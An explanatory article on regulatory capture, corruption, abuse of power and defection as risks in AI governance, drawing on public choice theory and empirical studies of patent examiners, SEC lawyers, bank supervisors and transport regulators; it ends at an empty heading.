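# Regulatory capture and abuse of power in AI governance, and how rules might resist them

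## What are capture, corruption and abuse of power?

Regulatory capture, corruption and abuse of power are ways the people who enforce a rule can defeat its purpose. In capture, regulation comes to serve the industry it should restrain. In corruption, an official sells decisions. In abuse of power, an official uses power for a purpose it was not granted for, such as punishing a critic. A fourth failure is defection, in which the enforcer breaks the rule. Banking, mining and aviation have long histories of such accusations. These failures now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have begun to give officials real power over it.

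A law against releasing dangerous AI models works only if somebody tests each model, decides whether it passes and stops the release if it fails. Those people have careers, employers and often political loyalties to think about. A regulator is a public body, or a private one acting under public authority, that makes or applies rules for an industry. "Enforcer" is a broader term for anyone whose decision puts a rule into effect, such as an inspector, an auditor, a minister or, under a treaty, a state.

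### What AI rules restrict, and who enforces them

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Its developer sets those numbers by training the model, which means running it on enormous amounts of text, images or practice tasks and adjusting the numbers to improve its output. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, can occupy tens of thousands of processors for months. The word "compute" refers to both this calculating work and the hardware that does it. The processors are AI chips, which specialise in doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. They come from chip factories called fabs, and very few fabs can make the most advanced chips.

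Rules can apply at several points along this path. A rule on training might require a licence for any run above a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a milder rule, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs to a class with extra safety duties. A rule on release might require tests, or an official's approval, before the public gets access. Rules on use govern what people do with a model once they have it. The law firm Cooley lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and critical infrastructure among the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The EU has now postponed the duties for high-risk uses. A rule on chip ownership might limit who can buy AI chips or require owners to register them. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most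 advanced AI chips to China.

Different bodies enforce different rules. Export-licensing officials and customs officers control the movement of chips. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and have models withdrawn, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. National authorities keep some responsibilities, including some oversight of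 AI in policing, border control, courts and finance, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. If states ever agreed by treaty to limit the training of frontier models, each would have to obey the limit and also enforce it on its own territory.

### Capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as the result or process by which regulation, in law or in application, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards what benefits the regulated firms, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This definition is stricter than common usage, since people often use "capture" for any regulation that disappoints them.

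Under this definition, a single lenient decision is not enough to establish capture. Legislatures can be captured as well as agencies, since an industry may get what it wants written into the statute. The industry must also have pushed for the policy, because firms can benefit from a rule when officials make mistakes, when an agency drifts, or when a rule that serves the public happens to serve them too. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

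People who allege capture most easily skip the requirement to say what the public interest is, which matters especially in AI because people disagree about the technology's effects. Someone who thinks frontier models could help cause mass deaths will see a quick approval as a betrayal, while someone who expects those models to speed up medicine will see a slow approval process as harmful to patients and perhaps a favour to companies already in the market. Both may say "capture", but until each states what the regulator owed the public, they have only restated their disagreement about AI. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, offers one workable standard, which is to use the purposes in statutes that a legislature has passed and courts have upheld. But if the industry shaped the statute, an agency can follow it faithfully and still serve the industry.

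Ordinary lobbying differs from capture, even when it succeeds. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese points out that lobbying can be observed but its influence can't, because influence is the difference between what regulators did and what they would have done without lobbying. He imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to replace rules costing tens of billions of dollars with rules costing billions. The firms gain from lobbying but are still worse off than with no regulation. The public may have lost nothing either, if the original rules would have cost far more than they were worth. Coglianese adds that bad regulation can also result from laziness, shortsightedness or incompetence.

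Lack of staff is another. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If a unit of that size lets a dangerous model through, the likeliest explanation may be that nobody had time to look. (Capture could still come in one step earlier, if companies had lobbied to keep the unit small.)

In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach calls their definition exceptionally demanding and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. He notes that the same facts can fit both illegitimate capture and a business that won the argument fairly. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, but defend it because they think people currently find capture far too often. Their strict standard is better suited to judging a particular agency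 than to designing a new one, since a legislature can sensibly guard against capture before anyone has proved it.

Capture can add regulation or weaken it. The older theory, which the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, concerned firms that want regulation because it keeps competitors out. An AI developer might favour a licensing procedure that only the largest companies can afford. Carpenter and Moss add what they call corrosive capture, where firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They think this form has caused most of the alarm in recent decades.

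How bad capture is depends on what remains of the regulation's value. Weak capture makes regulation less useful than it could be, but the public still does better with it than without it. Under strong capture the public would do better with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, put this into a simple formula. Let B stand for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, and C for the loss that capture causes. Let η be the smallest net benefit that would justify having the regulation at all. Without capture the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong when

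B − K − C < η

and weak when the loss is too small to push the total below that line. The tipping point is C = B − K − η.

Suppose that a testing requirement for frontier models prevents harm worth 100 and costs 60, with η set at zero. If capture destroys 10 of the value, the public still gains 30, so the capture is weak. If it destroys 50, the public loses 10 and the capture is strong. If the requirement prevented harm worth only 65 at the same cost, a loss of 10 would be enough to make the capture strong. The ProMarket piece uses "strong" differently, for cases in which the industry in effect writes and carries out the policy. Capture that is strong in one sense is often strong in the other, but a heavily influenced regulator can still leave the public better off than no regulator would if the harm it prevents is large enough.

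Under corrosive capture, officials may apply an approval procedure so weakly that it burdens companies little. The procedure can still do harm if hospitals or ministries trust the approval and drop their own checks. Abolishing it would remove the false assurance but leave the underlying danger. Carpenter and Moss therefore suggest that the answer to strong corrosive capture may be to replace the regulatory framework with a better one.

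### Corruption, abuse of power and defection

Transparency International, in *What is corruption?*, defines corruption as "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain". Dobson et al. also include harm to the public interest in their definition. Some philosophers find the emphasis on private gain too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* gives the example of police officers who fabricate evidence from a misplaced sense of justice, and so corrupt their office but gain nothing. The same entry points out that corruption is not always a crime. Before 1977, for example, US companies could lawfully bribe foreigners to win contracts.

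To sort the failures of enforcers, it is more useful to define corruption narrowly, as an enforcer trading an official decision for private gain. Capture, by contrast, can happen without payment or any sense of wrongdoing. Regulators who spend years among an industry's engineers may come to share their views and sincerely believe that what helps the industry helps everyone. Moss and Carpenter think that buying regulators outright is the exception in the United States, and that unspoken exchanges, through campaign money or the prospect of a job, are more typical.

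The example of the police officers with the fabricated evidence falls under abuse of power, which is the use of an enforcement power for a purpose it was not granted for. European law has a close equivalent. In the Esedra case, which Nordic Procurement Enforcement excerpts, an EU court held that an authority misuses its powers when it exercises them for a purpose other than the one for which it received them. The court asked for "objective, relevant and consistent evidence" of the hidden purpose. Such evidence is hard to find because the authority may have had the right to make the same decision for a different reason. ACA-Europe's *Abuse of discretionary power*, a glossary entry from an association of European administrative courts, is broader and includes decisions that overstep the limits of a power or violate principles such as equal treatment.

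Such abuse exploits discretion, an enforcer's freedom to decide a case without a fixed rule dictating the result. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, accepts in *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) that modern societies are too complex for officials to work without discretion. But it insists that the law must state how far the discretion extends and that a court or another independent body must be able to review its use. Officials who enforce AI rules need discretion because lawmakers cannot write down in advance every dangerous thing that next year's models might do.

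Defection means breaking a rule or agreement that one has a duty to obey or enforce. A company can defect by training a model in secret. An enforcer who defects does more damage, because the person who should detect the breach is committing it.

### One official, four failures

In a hypothetical country, no company may release a frontier model without the approval of one official, the commissioner. By law, she must refuse if tests show that the model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. A large developer submits a model, and its test results are borderline.

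The commissioner might show leniency towards the industry by approving the model after accepting the developer's own retest in place of an independent one, as the developer's staff had urged her to do. One such decision proves little, but the case for capture becomes serious if she does the same for every borderline model over three years and her records show that companies proposed each relaxation. The case fails if the companies' engineers had shown that the original test gave false alarms, because then they persuaded her on the merits. It is also weaker if her laboratory had no staff free to run an independent test.

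A single exchange is enough for corruption. If an official approves a model because its developer promised her a well-paid job, that is corruption even if the model later proves harmless. It is also corruption if she holds back a model that plainly passed until its developer pays her. A job offer that arrives a year after the approval is harder to judge, since it may be a delayed payment or the company may only be hiring someone who knows the field.

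Now suppose that the developer's chief executive has criticised the government, and a minister tells the commissioner to make the company wait. The commissioner orders a fourth round of tests, which no rival has faced. She is abusing her power by using it against an opponent, but the statute lets her order tests, so the public sees her as careful. It would also be an abuse if she approved a model because its developer supports the ruling party. That would resemble capture, but the pressure would have come from politicians.

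The last failure, in which the state exempts itself from the rule, may not show up in the commissioner's files. For example, the defence ministry might train an equally capable model and put it into service without submitting it, while the commissioner looks away. If the statute openly exempts the military, this breaks no rule, though the public may have good reason to dislike the exemption. Without such an exemption, the state has broken its own rule while holding companies to it. Under a treaty, the same breach would also deceive other governments, which may have restrained their own developers because they believed everyone else was doing so.

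An outsider usually sees only the decision. A letter approving the borderline model could result from capture, a bribe, a favour to a political ally, an overworked laboratory or an honest judgement that the developer was right. To tell these apart, an investigator would check the commissioner's finances for a bribe, her treatment of comparable companies for a favour, and the test logs for signs that the laboratory was overworked. To identify capture, the investigator would need to examine a series of decisions along with the companies' submissions on each.

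## Why would a regulator serve the industry it regulates?

In a democracy, the people who buy an industry's products can usually outvote the people who own it, so it is not obvious why regulation would ever favour the owners. The best-known explanations come from public choice, which studies politics by assuming that officials, voters and firms pursue their own interests. On that assumption, regulation depends heavily on who finds it worthwhile to try to influence it.

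### Concentrated and diffuse interests

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $1 billion each and give 250 million people benefits worth $40 each. The people would gain $10 billion and the firms would lose $5 billion, a net gain of $5 billion.

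A firm that could cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points would save $100 million on average, so it could reasonably spend up to that much on lawyers, lobbyists and favourable studies. A citizen who could raise the chance by one in a million would gain four thousandths of a cent on average, which is less than the value of the time she would need to read the first page of the proposal. She also gets her $40 if other people's campaigning gets the rule passed, so she has reason to leave the work to them, which economists call free riding.

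Firms can free-ride too, since one firm's lobbying success also helps its rivals. With only five firms this matters little, because each has enough at stake to act alone. If 5,000 small firms shared the same $5 billion cost, each would lose $1 million. A $50 million campaign that cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points would save them $500 million on average, but only $100,000 each, so no single firm would pay for it. They would need an association that could make its members contribute.

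Engstrom (2013) describes this classic kind of capture as a structural problem. It can happen without anyone being dishonest. The firms may sincerely believe the rule is bad, and the regulator may listen to everyone who turns up, but most of those people represent the firms.

### What industries want, and how they pay

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), used this logic to treat regulation as something that industries buy. His central claim was that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for its benefit. In his account, the state sells the use of its power to coerce. An industry may want cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, official help in fixing prices, or action on related products. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

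Established firms often prefer a barrier to entry to a cash subsidy. By Stigler's figures, the US quotas on imported oil cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every new company that entered the business to claim it, while a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

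The industry offers political parties votes and resources in return for favorable regulation. It can donate to campaigns, raise funds, employ party workers and rally its own members. Stigler suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can reward a congressman by hiring his law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

Elections are infrequent and cover hundreds of issues at once, so hardly anyone votes against a politician over a deal like the oil quotas. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes determined enemies of all ten, while the public that benefits barely notices. Industries still don't get everything they want. Small firms have votes too, and under the oil quotas the smallest refiners got import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

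Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks. By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railways, and every US state limited their size and weight. Farmers were a powerful group, so he expected higher weight limits in states with many farm trucks. He also expected higher limits in states with better roads, and in states where railways carried goods over long distances, because trucks competed with railways mainly on short hauls. All three relationships were in the expected direction. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

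Those results do not show that the railways or farmers caused the limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report Daniel Carpenter's alternative explanation that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads. Stigler also has cruder evidence, from only two states, that is harder to explain away. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Road safety does not explain why the limit depended on the number of stations.

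Stigler's second test, which gave his theory less support, used the dates when states first licensed eleven occupations, including barbers, dentists and embalmers. He expected licences to come earlier where an occupation was larger and more concentrated in cities. The statistically significant results all had the expected sign, but more than half of the estimates were not significant, and he called the results "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese add that a legislature trying to protect the public might also start licensing where most people used the service. Stigler's evidence was far weaker than his thesis, and the theory owes its influence more to its logic than to that evidence.

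### Why neither side gets everything

Stigler wrote mostly about what industries wanted. During the 1970s consumer groups became a force of their own, and in 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman published a version of the theory in which the regulator weighs both sides. Suppose she sets a price p. Her political support, M, falls as the price rises, because consumers resent it, but rises with the industry's profit, π, because firms reward her for it. She does best at the price where

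M<sub>π</sub> × dπ/dp = −M<sub>p</sub>

The left side is the support she gains from the industry by raising the price slightly. It equals the support that an extra dollar of profit brings (M<sub>π</sub>) times the extra profit from a small price rise (dπ/dp). The right side is the support she loses among consumers. If the left side is larger, she should raise the price further, and if it is smaller, she has already raised it too much.

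The regulator will set a price below the one a monopolist would choose. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a slightly lower price costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases consumers. She will also normally set the price above the competitive level if a dollar of profit gains her more support than a dollar of consumer losses takes away.

For example, suppose a product costs $10 to make and consumers buy 30 − p million units at a price of p dollars. Competition would bring the price down to $10. A monopolist would charge $20 and earn $100 million. If a dollar of industry profit wins the regulator 1.5 times as much support as a dollar of consumer loss loses her, she maximises her support by setting the price at $15. The industry then earns $75 million, but consumers are $87.5 million worse off than under competition, so society loses $12.5 million. If consumers organised well enough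 that a dollar of their losses counted as much as a dollar of profit, she would set the price at $10.

In this version, a regulator can heavily favour an industry and still disappoint it, so a company's complaints about its regulator are poor evidence that the regulator is independent.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

An industry can argue for a rule more easily when someone respectable wants the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that many of them already knew quite a lot, and that people from industry were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally,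 support them because they shut down the competition.

Regulators may like such a law because a uniform ban is easy to enforce and leaves them few decisions to get wrong. Yandle thought this explained some expensive rules that otherwise looked like mistakes. For example, US regulators had made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction at much lower cost.

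A licensing system for frontier AI models could attract a similar pair of supporters: people who fear the models, and large developers who want fewer rivals. The Baptists could still be right despite the bootleggers' support, since Sunday closing might reduce drunkenness even if it also makes bootleggers rich. The law would be captured if the bootleggers shaped it to work against that purpose, perhaps by keeping the penalties for illegal sales low. Yandle later called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, though economists and lawyers had by then applied it to subjects ranging from antitrust to the North American trade agreement.

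### The trouble with deregulation

In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas. This was hard to explain with Stigler's theory that regulation protects existing firms from new competitors, especially since airlines and trucking were two of his own examples. The public-choice economist Gordon Tullock had warned in 1978 that such reforms were hard to achieve, because people who expected to lose would resist loudly unless they were compensated. Industries also lost when the consumer, civil rights and environmental movements brought extensive new regulation despite business opposition, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out.

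Yandle argued that outside shocks had made the old protections less valuable. Higher fuel prices raised the cost of the roundabout routes and empty return trips that trucking regulation produced, and microwave and satellite links made the telephone monopoly obsolete. This is plausible, but he was explaining events that had already happened. Stigler's theory allowed similar after-the-fact explanations. He wrote in 1971 that rules burdensome to an industry were exceptional and that the same theory could explain them. If the theory can attribute an industry's wins to its own power and its losses to some other group's, it fits almost any outcome, and that fit is no evidence that a particular regulator is captured.

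A prediction made in advance is more useful because it can fail. In 1983, Yandle named energy regulation and the Postal Service's monopoly on first-class mail as likely candidates for reform. The US government later freed natural gas prices and opened wholesale electricity to competition. The Postal Service still has its monopoly on letters, so Yandle was right about one of the two, which is a modest record.

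### When the regulator knows more than the legislature

Stigler made little distinction between legislators, who write the rules, and officials, who apply them. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) separated the two and asked when an official would hide information from the legislature to benefit a company. Their model has a monopoly firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which decides what to pay both. Congress lacks the time and expertise to study the firm, so it relies on the agency's report.

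The firm's technology is either cheap or expensive, and only the firm always knows which. The firm can also reduce its costs through effort that nobody else can observe. The agency sometimes finds proof of which technology the firm has, and it can hide that proof but cannot forge it.

If Congress doesn't know which technology the firm has, it must pay enough to keep a firm with expensive technology in business. A firm with cheap technology can then pretend its technology is expensive, reach the same cost with less effort, and keep the difference. Laffont and Tirole call this gain an information rent, written here as Φ. If the agency reveals that the technology is cheap, Congress pays only what the firm needs and the rent disappears, so the agency's silence is worth Φ to the firm.

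Now suppose Congress pays the agency s₁ for delivering the proof and s₀ for reporting that it found nothing. By staying silent the agency gives up s₁ − s₀, and the firm has to make up at least that much. Doing so is inefficient, because bribes risk prosecution and an official may value a lavish dinner at less than it costs. Say the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar. Buying silence then costs the firm (1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀), which is not worth paying if

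(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

With a rent of $12 million and λ at 0.5, the agency's reward for revealing the proof must be at least $8 million. If secret payments become harder and λ rises to 2, $4 million is enough. Congress can also shrink Φ by reimbursing more of the firm's costs, which weakens its incentive to cut them. Laffont and Tirole find that Congress does best by doing some of this even though it makes the firm less efficient, so the threat of collusion hurts the public even if nobody takes a bribe.

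In this model, a group has power over the agency only if it gains from Congress's ignorance. In a simple market for favours, by contrast, the group willing to pay most should win. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a factory whose pollution harms its neighbours. Congress sets a lower output when it is uninformed, so the agency's silence benefits the neighbours as well as the firm. Customers who want more output benefit from the truth, so they have no reason to pay the agency to hide it.

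An AI testing body would be in a similar position to the agency, since it might know that a model had failed a test for dangerous capabilities while ministers knew only that the testing was over. But Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. If the industry also has influence in the legislature, the legislators who should reward disclosure may prefer not to learn what the agency has found.

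### Influence without a bribe

Like Moss and Carpenter, Laffont and Tirole think hopes of a later job are more common than cash bribes. An official who sees which of her former colleagues the industry hired may decide on her own not to be too strict. Laffont and Tirole also mention personal friendships and the industry's ability to spare an agency trouble by not criticising it in public.

Career hopes can also make an official tougher. Yandle observed that lawyers and economists at an agency will tend to bring enforcement cases if doing so can raise their lifetime earnings. A company under investigation might well want to hire someone who has run such investigations. Only studies of real careers can show which effect is stronger.

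Relying on an industry for information can sway officials even when they want nothing from the industry. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens in US rulemaking, particularly on pollution. The law requires an agency to consider everything that interested parties submit but doesn't limit how much they send, whereas courts often limit the length of a brief. A well-funded company can submit studies, memoranda, comments and petitions for years, and threaten to sue if the agency overlooks something. Public-interest groups run out of money or experts and drop out, leaving officials with a record that comes mostly from industry.

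Wagner calls this information capture and argues that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist and companies are not trying to overwhelm them. Cases where companies have no such aim fit poorly with Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent by the industry, but the resulting rules may be much the same with or without intent.

*A Theory of Soft Capture* describes capture without any exchange of favours. A regulator can investigate a firm herself, or save effort by passing on the firm's own less accurate information, which leaves the firm with a larger rent. A small team evaluating AI models has an obvious temptation to rely on the developer, which already has the test results and the engineers who can explain them.

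Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) starts with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant Citibank's late fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit-card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Smiley lost.

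The regulator need not have acted in bad faith. Kwak accepts that sparing banks from fifty different sets of state rules might have made credit cheaper, and an official could honestly have believed it. He wants to explain why regulators in the years before the financial crisis so often settled such questions in the banks' favour. Part of his answer, as ProMarket summarises it, is that regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group. He argues that high status and social ties have a similar effect. A regulator who admires the bankers she meets, and meets few of their customers, may find the bankers' arguments more convincing than they deserve.

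Kwak (2016) concedes to critics in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that cultural capture is hard to prove. Any regulatory decision has several sufficient causes, and nobody collects data on things like which regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. One way to tell cultural capture from fair persuasion would be to check whether an official gives the same argument less weight when someone outside the industry makes it.

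## How strong is the evidence that regulators are captured?

Most allegations of capture begin with a decision that pleased an industry, but such a decision can have many causes. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that generations of researchers have found correlations between what agencies did and what industries wanted, but that few have ruled out innocent explanations, such as the industry and the public wanting the same thing. Following the definition he wrote with Moss, he argues that an accuser must show that policy shifted away from the public interest because the industry wanted the shift and had the means to bring it about.

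Some famous evidence of capture is weak. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would side with the railways more as it grew older. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture. But as Carpenter and Moss point out, it contains only a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter. Although the letter is decent evidence of what the railways hoped for, it doesn't show how the commission later behaved.

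When historians checked other alleged cases of capture, they found that the evidence didn't support them. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers assumed that existing stations had arranged this to keep out competitors. According to Wallach, David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the records and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs didn't want to lose their frequencies. Broadcasters disagreed with one another, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

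### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best statistical evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide which inventions deserve a patent, and many leave after a few years for better-paid work at law firms that file patent applications. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions but rarely have time to check them properly, so an examiner who wants to help a firm usually can.

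In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms those examiners later joined. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialised unit, so examiners could not choose easy applications from firms they liked. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6%. The lowest of these estimates controls for some examiners being lenient with everyone and some firms filing better applications.

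An examiner might still have granted a firm's applications because she admired its work, and then applied for a job there for the same reason. Several other results make this less likely:

- Examiners were also lenient to firms that never hired them but had offices in the same ZIP code as the firm that did. The difference was about 5 percentage points.
- Leniency towards future employers averaged 16 points in years when private employers were hiring strongly, and 7.4 points when hiring was weak.
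- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, which is also where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
- Later patents cited the patents that went to future employers 21 to 27% less often, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

Together, these results are strong evidence that job prospects changed decisions for the worse. They don't establish what the law firms intended, which Carpenter's standard requires. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that the pattern needs no explicit deal, since an examiner may avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job.

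The effect on the whole system was also small. Examiners who later joined law firms handled only 7% of the applications. Even if all of those had come from their future employers, an extra 11.9 points would have raised the office's overall grant rate by less than one percentage point. These examiners also seem to have been otherwise good at their jobs. Excluding grants to future and prospective employers, later patents cited their grants 6 to 9% more often than their colleagues'. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore don't conclude that the government should restrict such moves. A ban might keep talented people from joining the office.

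### When job prospects make officials tougher

Whether the revolving door weakens enforcement depends on why employers hire former officials. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, law firms want someone with friends at the agency, so an official improves her job prospects by going easy on their clients. Under the human capital hypothesis, law firms want skill in enforcement, which she can show by winning hard cases. Yandle described this latter effect.

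deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Since 93% of the cases ended in settlements, wins and losses were of little use as a measure. The researchers looked instead at how much money the SEC collected, whether prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

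SEC lawyers who left for private firms had collected more money than other SEC lawyers in cases that involved money, but their cases were no more or less likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The differences were clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had collected 28% more than those who joined a firm in the middle of the range. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. The human capital hypothesis predicts this pattern, because firms that regularly face the SEC can recognise which of its lawyers are effective.

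There were also some signs of rent seeking. Enforcement was weaker on certain measures when the lawyers who joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or when their new firms already employed many former SEC staff.

The largest gap in this study is that it leaves out investigations the SEC drops, because the SEC does not publish them. The safest way for a lawyer to please a future employer might be never to bring the case. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of this in cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been difficult to drop, and found no difference in how hard the lawyers pursued them. This result is only mildly reassuring. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas 2019) calls the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

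The SEC and patent results conflict less than they appear to. As Tabakovic and Wollmann note, the finding about tougher SEC lawyers does not cover how they treat particular defendants. A lawyer could be hard on almost everyone, make an exception for the firm she hopes to join, and still have a tough record on average, which looks roughly like the pattern among patent examiners.

### Banks with two supervisors

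A regulator can be lenient for reasons that have nothing to do with jobs. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Inconsistent Regulators*, using the many US banks where a state supervisor and a federal one take turns carrying out the main inspection, every 12 or 18 months. The law sets the timetable without regard to the bank's health, so if the two supervisors consistently give the same bank different ratings, the difference probably comes from the supervisors.

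The ratings run from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in serious trouble. Between 1996 and 2010, federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and state supervisors made 55% of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore got worse after a federal inspection and partly recovered after a state one. State supervisors' leniency seems to have done harm. A bank whose federal and state ratings were further apart by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) was 40% more likely to become a problem bank later. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove leniency caused the trouble.

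Concern for the local economy is the best-fitting explanation for this leniency, which a critic could easily take for capture. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap by about half. State supervisors were also more lenient where they spent less on training and had fewer experienced examiners. Leniency was unrelated to a state's record of convictions for official corruption. States where more examiners moved on to jobs in finance had stricter supervisors, the opposite of what the rent-seeking hypothesis predicts.

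The finding on jobs deserves some caution because Agarwal and colleagues used the share of examiners who moved into finance to measure both the revolving door and the examiners' ability. If able examiners are stricter and also get more job offers, their ability could hide some favouritism. The conclusion also changed between versions. In an earlier draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. State supervisors objected that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve system, whose own examiners did well in the comparison, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

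Banks gained from this leniency whatever its cause, but it was capture only if they worked to bring it about. Otherwise, a supervisor who spares a weak bank to protect local jobs is making a political choice, possibly a bad one.

### Railways, trucks and airlines

We cannot tell from averages like these whether a particular agency served its industry. The oldest accusations of capture concern the transport regulators that Stigler and other early capture theorists had in mind.

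The evidence that the Interstate Commerce Commission was captured varies by industry. In 1911, contrary to Olney's prediction, it refused the big railways a general rise in freight rates, and by the 1970s several large railways were bankrupt. The evidence is stronger for trucking, which Congress put under the commission in 1935. Trucking companies needed the commission's permission to serve a route, and existing companies could object to newcomers.

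The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, is a better example. It let no new major airline start for four decades. According to an article from the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, the board also tied permitted profits to the costs that airlines reported, which encouraged them to overspend. Passengers paid for this in higher fares. In the mid-1970s, an airline that flew only within California, and so was outside the board's control, charged less than half as much to fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco as the board's airlines charged for the slightly longer trip from Boston to Washington.

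Some facts are still hard to explain as capture. The board made profitable routes subsidise flights to small cities, which pleased members of Congress more than it pleased airlines. Wallach also recounts that the leaders of the transport commissions came to accept the criticism and began dismantling the rules themselves, and Congress followed. Deregulation was already hard to explain with Stigler's theory, and it is harder if the supposedly captured officials led it. Carpenter and Moss think the board of the early 1970s comes closest to meeting their definition of capture, but even in that case they call proof of how far the capture went "elusive".

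### The Gulf oil spill

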